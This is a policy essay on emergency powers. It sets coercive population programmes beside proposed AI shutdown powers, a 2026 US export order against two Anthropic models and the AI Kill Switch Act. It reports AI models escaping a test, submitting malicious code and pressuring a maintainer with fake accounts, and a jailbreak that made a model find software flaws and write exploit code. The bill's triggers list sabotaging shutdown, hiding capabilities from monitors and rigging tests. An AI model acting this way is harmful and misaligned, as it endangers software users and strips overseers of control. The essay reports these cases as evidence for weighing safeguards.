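Statistics on emergency powers in general draw on many more cases, though they concern a different kind of harm. Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This increase is relative, so a yearly risk of 2 percent would rise to 3.5 percent. They used expert ratings to identify 54 cases of erosion, as they report in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy*.

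*When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney 2019), an earlier version of the paper, gave an estimate of 59 percent, so the exact figure depends a good deal on the analysis. The direction of cause is also uncertain. A leader who already means to weaken the courts may declare an emergency to do so, and a rebellion may lead to both the emergency and the weakening of the courts.

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt studied whether emergency powers save lives in natural disasters, using data from up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They scored each constitution on how easily the government could declare an emergency and on what powers it then gained, such as the power to suspend rights, seize property, censor the press or dissolve parliament. For disasters affecting the same number of people, more died where the constitution gave the government more powers. The power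 to suspend rights accounted for most of this. How easily a government could declare an emergency made no clear difference to deaths overall.

The link held whether or not the government had declared an emergency, which is hard to explain if the powers themselves cause deaths. Bjørnskov and Voigt suspect that governments use disasters as a pretext. Another possibility is that countries that write sweeping powers into their constitutions also handle floods badly, for reasons that controls for income, region and type of government do not capture. The study gives good reason to doubt that broad powers reliably save lives, but much weaker reason to think they cause deaths.

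Governments all faced COVID-19, but about half declared a state of emergency in the first half of 2020 and the rest relied on ordinary law. V-Dem, the Swedish research project whose expert ratings Lührmann and Rooney used, judged that pandemic measures put 48 countries at high risk of democratic decline and 34 at medium risk, and were unlikely to do such harm in 47 others. These ratings describe risks early in the pandemic and do not show which democracies later declined, but they suggest that a government can respond to an emergency without giving up the usual checks.

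Avoiding a formal declaration of emergency is not always safer. A contributor to Verfassungsblog argued that a declaration helps to contain exceptional powers, whereas powers taken under ordinary law can become normal. The Israel Democracy Institute found in 2026 that leaders in five once-stable democracies had used formal emergency powers, ordinary laws with similar effects, and the language of emergency. India's sterilisation drive had the same mixture. The government silenced opponents under the Emergency, but officials recruited men for sterilisation through ration rules and staff orders that needed no emergency law. Safeguards that apply only to declared emergencies would have missed most of this recruitment.

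### The case for strong powers

Governments can also do great harm by acting too late or doing too little. Strong powers are most valuable when each week of delay means more deaths and individuals cannot protect themselves through their own choices. Chachko and Linos, in *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, argue that legislatures are often too gridlocked to deal with economic crises, pandemics and energy shortages, and that governments will use emergency powers anyway. They want courts to accept even measures that change society permanently, but only if the measures have broad support across parties and institutions, do not fall hardest on vulnerable groups, and have a time limit. President Bush's rescue of the car industry in 2008 passes their test, while President Trump's border wall and President Biden's cancellation of student debt fail it.

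Requiring consensus would have been a weak safeguard against the population programmes, because support for slower population growth was very broad among American experts around 1970, and the Indian government had jailed its opponents by the time the drive began. The rule about vulnerable groups would have protected people better, because the poor bore nearly all of the burden. However, Chachko and Linos intend their test for stable democracies with strong courts, and the Indian Supreme Court yielded to the government just as the drive was beginning.

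A government can also act quickly and on a large scale without coercing anyone, as the public works in drought-stricken Maharashtra showed. Voluntary measures are not enough in every emergency, since one person who ignores a quarantine can infect many others. Even Kemp, who is highly critical of emergency powers in *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021), accepts that lockdowns saved millions of lives.

Kemp argues that rulers overestimate how badly the public will behave. He writes that disaster researchers have found mass panic to be rare and cooperation common, while officials often panic and then send in troops or expand surveillance. He cites a finding that nearly half of the early fall in coronavirus transmission came from people changing their behaviour before governments ordered it. He also cites a review of 20 kinds of pandemic measure that ranked policing, surveillance and declaring an emergency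 among the seven least effective.

Some of his evidence is anecdotal, such as his contrast between Taiwan's success and the failures of Britain and the United States. The population programmes do not show officials fearing panic, but planners in both India and China made a related mistake by expecting too little of ordinary couples. In Matlab and Yicheng, people needed much less pressure than the experts had thought.

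### Eight questions for an emergency power

The cases suggest eight questions to ask of any emergency power, though the evidence behind them is uneven.

1. Is the evidence open to outside challenge? Song's projections impressed China's leaders when hardly anyone there could check them, and Enke's result reached President Johnson without its assumptions. The support is moderate. Critics published freely in India and the United States before 1975 and changed little.
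2. Is the trigger observable? Neither Ehrlich's forecast nor India's "internal disturbance" gave outsiders anything to check at the time. Bjørnskov and Voigt also found more deaths from earthquakes and similar disasters where constitutions listed many grounds for an emergency. The support is fairly weak, because none of the population programmes had a clear trigger to compare with these.
3. Are the means reversible and limited? The support is strong, since a woman in Matlab could change her mind and most sterilised people could not. Reversible means limit the damage from coercion but do not prevent it, as Indian women found when clinics refused to remove their IUDs.
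4. Are quotas avoided? This has the strongest support. India, China and Peru show the same pressure passing from ministers to junior staff to the poor, and sterilisations in Peru fell steeply once the ministry dropped its targets.
5. Are funders separate from evaluators? The Ford Foundation's many roles in Delhi and the United Nations award of 1983 both suggest that they should be. The support is only moderate, and Matlab is a partial exception. The same institute ran the service and counted the births, but outside economists could reanalyse its data and correct the estimates.
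6. Can those burdened appeal to an independent body? The support is strong. A judge restrained the American programme and an ombudsman helped to stop Peru's, while Indians lost the protection of the courts just as the drive began. The appeal has to come quickly to help the person concerned, and it came too late for the Relf sisters.
7. Does the power expire? India's Emergency had no end date, and the Chinese Party's talk of thirty years bound nobody. But none of these programmes stopped because a time limit ran out, so the support is moderate at best. Kemp points out that Roman dictators served for at most six months and rarely abused the office, but also that the United States had 32 national emergencies in force in February 2020, the oldest nearly 40 years old. A sunset clause needs somebody who is willing to refuse the renewal.
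8. Are its use published and its errors compensated? Publicity has fairly strong support from Peru, and from Madhya Pradesh, where officials withdrew their 2020 vasectomy order once newspapers had reported it. There is little evidence that compensation prevents abuse, because governments have so rarely paid it. The nearest thing is the federal penalty that led Texas to check consent forms. The main reason to compensate people is that the state has injured them.

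Most of these safeguards would delay a government only slightly. A ban on quotas causes no delay, and an appeal can follow an urgent order if the order is reversible and someone hears the appeal within days. Outside review of the evidence takes longest, and in a real emergency part of it may have to wait until after the government has acted.

### Safeguards with little support

Consent forms, which are popular because they are cheap and leave a record, are poor evidence of consent when the programme itself collects and keeps them. The Relf case, the Indian Health Service audit and Peru's campaign all showed this. The forms became more useful when an outside payer could inspect them and refuse to pay.

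Ethics reviews were also ineffective when nobody had to follow them. Berelson rated compulsion poorly on ethics in his review, but the Ford Foundation's Delhi office still considered compulsory sterilisation. The Cairo agreement was not binding either, and Peru set sterilisation quotas despite it.

A donor's withdrawal can also do less good than it seems to. USAID eventually stopped paying for sterilisation incentives in Bangladesh, but the government continued the payments, and much of USAID's monitoring ended along with its funding.

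## Whether the comparison with AI holds

Writers have been comparing AI warnings with the population alarm for several years. An early example, Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023), compared Paul Ehrlich with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who expects a superhumanly capable AI to kill everyone on Earth. The essay argues both that Yudkowsky must be wrong because Ehrlich was, and that such warnings are dangerous in themselves because governments that believed Ehrlich went on to forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China, without separating the two claims. The argument from coercion is much stronger than the weak argument from Ehrlich's failure, although it supports less than the people who use it often want it to.

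### Who makes the comparison

James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues mainly from past predictions that failed. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by CSIS, he lists predictions of famine, overpopulation and peak oil, and calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. He also argues that rules made in fear would slow growth and hurt poorer people more than elites. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within days, *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (Issues & Insights, 2026) printed his words above a famine forecast by Ehrlich.

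The blogger Scott Alexander thinks AI may well destroy humanity, but his essay on eugenics and population control, Astral Codex Ten's *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck*, never mentions AI. He quotes Ehrlich's view that America should have helped India to sterilise every man with three or more children: "Coercion? Perhaps, but coercion in a good cause." Most of the essay is a dialogue, but Alexander himself endorses the view that past atrocities should rarely restrict what people may say or believe, because a society that bans an opinion loses the ability to correct itself.

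Another of Alexander's characters argues that if Ehrlich had been right, mass sterilisation would have been the only way to save the world. Alexander rejects her conclusion but admits that the problem bothers him. Part of the answer is that Matlab's voluntary service lowered fertility while India's sterilisation drive apparently did not, so even a correct forecast would not have made force the best response.

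Kevin Frazier, who writes on AI law for the Cato Institute, worries in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026) that fear of AI will make it normal for American officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has occurred. Earlier that year he urged state legislators not to "move fast and ban things" (Frazier, *Beware of panic policies*), and neither argument depends on AI being safe.

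### Why one failed forecast proves little

Ehrlich was wrong because farmers raised their yields and couples had fewer children. Neither fact bears on whether engineers can control a very capable AI system. A sceptic who uses his failure as evidence against AI warnings has to treat both as expert predictions of catastrophe and show that such predictions nearly always fail. Lewis's list cannot show this, because he chose predictions that had failed.

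One of Lewis's examples even counts against his argument. He mocks a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people, saying that Covid-19 killed 7 million. That is roughly the number of confirmed deaths, but the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone, so the prediction was not far off.

A further difficulty is that nobody would be left to look back on a correct warning of human extinction, so the record would contain only warnings that did not come true, whether the risk had been tiny or large. This is not evidence for any particular warning, and it does not apply to disasters that leave survivors.

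The comparison does justify asking for forecasts that could fail. Pessimists Archive reasonably asks by what date Yudkowsky would admit he was wrong. Some AI forecasters have now given dates. According to *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects an AI that can match the staff of an AI lab sometime in 2027. That forecast would test the group's view of how fast AI is improving, but not its view of what happens next.

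### How far the coercion argument goes

A warning can be true and still lead to abuse. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were real, and according to City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five*, they began an era of executive power that has only expanded since. The law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin think that many American emergency powers have become "near-blank checks" for the president (Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026)).

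Part of the pressure for drastic measures comes from the size of the feared harm, even when its probability is low. The world has about 8.3 billion people, so a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone means 83 million expected deaths. That is ten times the number of people India sterilised in 1976–77. Anyone who compares only those totals could defend almost any measure while thinking the disaster very unlikely. Limits on what a government may do therefore need a basis other than doubt about the forecast.

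Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, offer a way to tell which measures need the most justification. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people not directly responsible for that harm, and bypasses normal government process. India's sterilisation drive did all three. Kapoor and Narayanan also ask supporters of AI restrictions to say in advance where they would stop, because a restriction that rivals can evade creates pressure for a harsher one. Similarly, in China, births rose under the new limit and the leadership responded with the campaign of 1983.

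But strong alarm and foreign money were also behind the programmes in Matlab and Taiwan, which did not use mass force. The coercion argument is a reason to put safeguards on AI emergency powers, but it does not show that governments should have no such powers. Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* predicts that fear of AI will "legitimize permanent emergency governance", and the coercion argument gives little support to that prediction.

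### What AI experts believe

In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that ranked human extinction caused by AI with pandemics and nuclear war among the dangers the whole world should treat as urgent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites it as a sign of broad consensus. In October 2025 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's pioneers, signed a stronger statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support.

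Survey results are more mixed. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 answered a question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, a gap which implies that a minority gave very high figures. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

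*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 above 10 percent for 18 of 24 risks if business continued as usual, and for five of them even if governments and companies took practical precautions. But the study counted a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe. A single severe hurricane can cause a financial loss that large, so these estimates are weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

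Individual researchers have given much higher estimates. Those of Evan Hubinger and Buck Shlegeris below come from Wennerberg, those of Geoffrey Irving and Marcus Williams from Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, and Alexander's from Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

| Who | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans within ten years | Over 10% |
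| Shlegeris, safety researcher | Within a year, AI that its makers cannot control kills or enslaves people, or otherwise ends normal life | Perhaps 20% |
| Alexander | AI causes human extinction, no date | 20% to 33% |
| Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Human extinction, no date | About 50% |
| Williams, OpenAI | Human extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

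These people were answering different questions, and their numbers are judgements rather than counts of past cases. The people who volunteer such numbers may also be more worried than their colleagues. Still, the warnings now come from senior people in the field. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training AI models from human feedback, said in September that he saw "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in the very near term (Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

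Other experts and commentators reject this view. The psychologist Steven Pinker has been sceptical of such scenarios since at least 2018. Philip Ball, a science writer, thinks that working in AI makes people less reliable as forecasters (Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*) and that the industry imposed the extinction story on everyone else (Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*). *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026) argues that AI is many different tools and that existing law, with some changes, can deal with them. Critics of the AI Impacts survey say that asking people for the probability of extinction may put the idea in their heads. When a University College London survey let researchers describe their worries in their own words, only 3 percent raised an apocalypse, according to Intelligibberish's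 *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). But an open question shows what people think of first, and someone who considers a 5 percent risk serious may not mention it.

AI researchers disagree with each other more than American demographers did around 1970. They differ widely on how likely an AI disaster is, as well as on what to do.

### Who pays for the argument

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has been the largest private funder of research on AI risk. It spends mainly the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, and had spent roughly $336 million on AI safety by 2023. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, tokens worth about $665 million. Open Philanthropy has also funded AI Impacts, the group behind the best-known survey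 of expert opinion. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raises a related concern that effective altruism, the movement to which many of these donors and researchers belong, focuses on speculative dangers over present ones.

Opponents of regulation also have plenty of money and can spend it directly on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules on AI, said it raised $125 million in 2025, with large gifts from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. New Humanist points out that Peter Thiel, an early critic of fear-driven AI regulation, has invested in several AI companies. But the industry is not united, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

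No single funder holds as many roles in AI as the Ford Foundation held in India's family planning programme, and rival donors give each side an incentive to find the other's mistakes. But AI companies employ many of the people who warn about their models and many of those who test them, so the question about separating funders from evaluators applies to the companies as much as to the charities.

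### Where AI differs

The population programmes acted on the bodies of poor people, while most AI powers fall first on a few rich companies. A company that receives a shutdown order can hire lawyers and reach a judge within days, which a man in Uttawar could not do. A special appeal is therefore less urgent for developers than for everyone else who loses something. A hospital that relies on a withdrawn model, for example, may not legally count as a party to the case. Kapoor and Narayanan note that restrictions on companies can cut off the wider public to stop a few criminals. Quotas also look less dangerous with AI, though they could return if officials or companies had to report a fixed number of suspicious users.

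Most AI orders are also reversible. A government can restore a model far more easily than a surgeon can reverse a sterilisation, so the question about reversible means is easier to satisfy. The American government restricted encryption software as a danger to law enforcement, then lifted most of the controls after court rulings and policy changes, and encryption went on to protect online banking. But some losses are permanent. Pessimists Archive argues that slowing AI will kill people whom new drugs could have saved. Inaction can also be irreversible, because nobody can recall every copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) once a developer has published them.

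Speed is a better reason for giving governments more freedom to act. Population growth took decades, and China's leaders had time to watch the results in Yicheng before deciding whether to keep the one-child rule. A cyberattack carried out by an AI could do its damage in hours, before outside experts could review the evidence, so that safeguard is weaker in a true emergency. Because the review would have to happen afterwards, a clear trigger written in advance and a short expiry date become more important. Not all AI risks move this fast. A government worried about what models may be able to do in two years has time to publish its evidence.

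Two incidents also provide more direct evidence. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, another Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

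Ehrlich also had some direct evidence, in the failed harvests of 1965 and 1966. He could not rerun a harvest to find the cause, whereas the institute could replay its test under different conditions. This strengthens the case for insisting on open evidence and an observable trigger, because officials can no longer say there is nothing to observe. The incidents show models and their users doing serious wrong on a small scale, but the claim that AI will kill everyone still depends on argument.

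The last difference is that a government with very capable AI could watch people and enforce its orders with far fewer helpers who might refuse. India's drive needed teachers, clerks, doctors and policemen, and some of them were slow to cooperate. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts named the centralisation of power as one of the five risks that would stay above 10 percent even with precautions. This risk strengthens the case for independent appeal, expiry and publication, which all depend on somebody outside the government being able to resist it. It equally strengthens the case against leaving the same capability with an unaccountable company. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects politicians to abandon their commitment to liberty once the danger is visible enough, so it would be safer to write the limits before then.

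### When an early warning worked

Waiting for certainty can be a mistake too. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, argues that building a regulator takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late to respond in proportion. They would avoid heavy regulation for now and spend public money on reporting rules, testing and protection for whistleblowers. India's experience suggests some caution about building such capacity early, since Sanjay Gandhi took over camps and quotas that others had set up for milder purposes. But most of what Winter and Bullock want to build would give a government information, whereas a sterilisation camp could only be used to sterilise people.

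Protecting the ozone layer is the best-known case of governments acting early on an expert warning and being right. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed the theory for years. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had settled what caused the loss.

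The protocol was binding but began modestly, with richer countries agreeing to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. As the evidence grew stronger, governments replaced the cut with a complete phase-out. Independent panels reviewed the science at least every four years. Poorer countries got ten extra years and a fund to cover their costs, and essential uses such as asthma inhalers could continue for a time. Countries have since phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-destroying chemicals the treaty controls, and scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover by about 2066.

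Outsiders could check compliance without relying on anyone's records. In 2018 scientists measuring the air at distant stations reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

The treaty acted on anticipated harm, as Ehrlich wanted governments to do. But it restricted the makers and users of the chemicals, and governments adopted it through ordinary diplomacy and ratification. It did well on open evidence, limits on the means used, and help with the costs. It has no expiry date, but regular scientific review served much of the purpose of a sunset clause.

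AI would be harder to control with such a treaty. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, could expect to sell the substitutes. No country gained a military advantage by cheating. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that AI has a physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, and think rivals can catch up with the leading models within months. A developer that gave up its best model could still sell its older ones, but it would lose customers to any competitor that refused to stop.

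## Orders to withdraw or shut down AI models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone until 1 July. The United States had no law on AI emergencies, and officials used an export law instead. Legislators in Washington, London and California have proposed powers designed for AI emergencies.

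### The June order

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, only three days earlier. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was limited to a small group of organisations, which could use it to defend computer systems.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Such a letter needs no public consultation and takes effect immediately. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds for the letter. A 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation covers goods and technology at risk of reaching the military intelligence services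 of countries such as China and Russia. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export, so the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign staff.

Both uses of the law were new. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export law to such remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had the power.

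Lutnick's letter mentioned the danger from Chinese and Russian military intelligence, according to a Reuters report summarised in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026). The letter did not explain what had made the danger urgent. That evening Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), in which it said the letter had arrived at 5:21 p.m. and complained that officials had described their evidence only orally.

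The evidence came from researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and sells its own AI models. They had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable identify weaknesses in software. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the weakness it had found. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on less capable models, including some from competitors. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many of these models found the same weaknesses, and every model tested could write the same demonstration code.

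Anthropic had a large commercial interest in that result, and the government may have known things it did not share. But comparing Fable with other models was the right test, because withdrawing a model protects almost nobody if people can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic had made a first comparison by the evening of the order, so officials could probably have asked for one beforehand and delayed the order by a day at most.

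They did have a reason to hurry. By Anthropic's own account, Mythos could find and exploit software weaknesses better than all but the most skilled human experts. If the jailbreak had unlocked those abilities in Fable, very many people could have used them over the weekend.

### Getting the models back

The order applied "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which drew on a copy of the letter. The order was difficult to challenge in court because the 2018 export law exempts decisions made under it from the general statute that lets judges review federal agencies. A challenger therefore has to argue that the department exceeded its legal powers altogether.

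One customer, the American company Legion LegalTech, had built its product on Fable. It sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion had done nothing wrong but had lost a service it paid for, and the order gave it no other way to object.

On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked what the evidence was, who had evaluated it, whether other models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first, and what would get the order lifted. A written order could have provided most of this information on the first day.

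Lutnick restored access in stages. On 26 June he let approved organisations use Mythos, in a letter noting that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the remaining restrictions. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) puts the standoff at 18 days.

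By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. It had also promised the government early access to some future models, staff to work with official testers, and computing power for government research.

Some of these commitments may well make the models safer. But Lutnick withheld something valuable and returned it in instalments, without publishing a standard that Anthropic had to meet. President Johnson's officials had handled wheat for India in much the same way. Withholding wheat could leave people hungry, a far greater harm than losing Fable, but in both cases the party under pressure could not tell how much it had to concede.

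The government also got a company to restrict a model without ordering it to. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, it limited access to a small group of partners at the government's request and told officials who the partners were. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system for such cooperation, but in October the administration had still not published the framework for it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the result as licensing in all but name. As in India, safeguards that apply only to formal emergency measures would not cover this kind of pressure.

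### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat and one of the four who wrote to Lutnick, introduced his own bill on 23 July with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The week before, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had disclosed an attack by an AI agent. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the agent turned out to be running on OpenAI models that had broken out of a test.

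Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model. The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American computer networks. If both houses don't pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and Lieu would have to reintroduce it.

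It covers companies that sell access to an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous calendar year. Purely academic and non-commercial operators are exempt. The agency would have to update these definitions within 90 days and then every year.

The bill would not cover a start-up with a very capable model but no sales yet. It probably also would not cover a company that only publishes its weights for others to download, though a shutdown order could do little about copies already downloaded.

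The Secretary may issue an order after determining that one of four kinds of incident has occurred:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend, and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
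- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

Only the second trigger includes a number. Outsiders can count deaths, but a trigger that depends on deaths comes late, as famine declarations do. The other three allow the government to act before anyone is hurt, but they are much harder to check, and the fourth is very broad. AI models sometimes cheat on their tasks, for instance by rigging a software test instead of fixing the program, and a model that does this is arguably pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. A Secretary who wanted to find an incident at a large AI company could usually find one quickly.

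The bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing, which is sensible because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose. But the attack on Hugging Face began in a test at OpenAI. A lawyer could argue either that the exemption ended when the models escaped or that the whole episode was part of the test.

The bill also lets the Secretary act only after an incident has happened. The Amazon jailbreak would probably not have qualified, since people had manipulated Fable on purpose and no harm had followed. The requirement would have spared Anthropic's customers an order that now looks unnecessary. But if the jailbreak had been as serious as officials feared, the Secretary would have had to wait for the damage. Because the bill leaves export law unchanged, the Commerce Department could use that law again whether or not the threat was serious.

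Anthropic has reportedly offered legislators its own draft, which would let the government act before a disaster, but only against imminent and catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Critics quoted in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) objected that technology companies would be deciding how many deaths are acceptable. If the evidence is good, it is better to act on an imminent danger than to wait for a disaster. But someone then has to judge a forecast, and that should not be the company that made the model.

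### What the Secretary could order

Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order. The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It could require suspending particular accounts, cutting off all users or shutting the system down.

When the agency writes its rules, it must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether to require that companies be able to take milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version. Anthropic's solution in June was one such milder step. Fable stayed available, and an older model handled the requests that the new filter blocked. A proportionality rule might have led officials to that solution sooner, but the bill does not define proportionality or specify who would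 check that an order meets it.

A company under an order must preserve the model's weights, which keeps the shutdown reversible. It must also tell users how the order affects them, as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The agency then verifies compliance by audit or inspection.

Fines can reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for disobeying an order, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The smallest company the bill covers earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so the larger fine would be more than fourteen times that. A company that earns $50 billion a year from AI takes in $137 million a day and could keep a profitable model running for some time if money were its only concern. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order, which is probably the stronger threat.

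The power may be weaker than its sponsors intend because, under one clause, a violation that results from a technical defect does not count if the company fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for late paperwork but far too long for an off switch that fails during an attack.

### The timetable for an appeal

The company can ask the Secretary to reconsider, and it can go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, either afterward or instead. The last column below applies the bill's time limits to the June order, as if Homeland Security had issued it.

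| Step | Time allowed | Applied to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Order takes effect | As soon as practicable | Friday 12 June, 5:21 p.m. |
| Company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours; the order stays in force | Sunday 14 June, 5:21 p.m. |
| Secretary answers | Five days; silence counts as refusal | Friday 19 June |
| Company petitions the D.C. Circuit | 60 days from the order | Tuesday 11 August |
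| Court rules | No deadline | Unknown |
| Secretary reports to Congress | No deadline | Unknown |
| Order ends | No date | Unknown |

The company has up to 60 days to file in court and does not appear to have to wait for the Secretary's answer, so it could file as early as the Monday. The bill denies a stay, or suspension of the order, only while the Secretary reconsiders, and the court could probably grant one under its ordinary powers. Without a stay, an order could end before the court rules, because the D.C. Circuit usually takes many months to decide a case and the real order in June lasted less than three weeks.

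The first appeal has little value because it goes to the official who issued the order, who can reject it by doing nothing. A refusal without reasons also leaves the company with nothing to rebut in court. Customers cannot use either procedure, so they would need another legal ground to sue, as Legion did.

H.R. 9917 sets no expiry date for an order or for the power itself. The Secretary must report the incident, the order and the company's name to Congress, but could do so a year later. The bill also exempts any nonpublic information a company submits from federal and state disclosure laws. Some secrecy is necessary, since a full account of a jailbreak would help people repeat it, but the exemption would also cover harmless information. The Secretary could publish the government's own findings but would not have to.

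### The British proposal

Some British MPs had proposed a shutdown power before the June order. The Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled new clause 12 as an amendment to a government cyber security bill, with the support of eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives and a member of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party. The clause, UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would let ministers make regulations giving the Secretary of State power to shut down AI systems or whole data centres.

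The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe harm to human life on a large scale.

This trigger is better than H.R. 9917's in one respect. The minister can act before anyone dies, but only after something has gone wrong that engineers can examine. The trigger would not have covered the Amazon jailbreak, because nobody had broken into anything.

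The minister would have seven days to give Parliament the order and the reasons for it, and to take reasonable steps to arrange a debate in both Houses. Data centres would have to install shutdown equipment and hold regular exercises. After an order, they could resume work only once they had reported what happened and taken steps to prevent a repeat.

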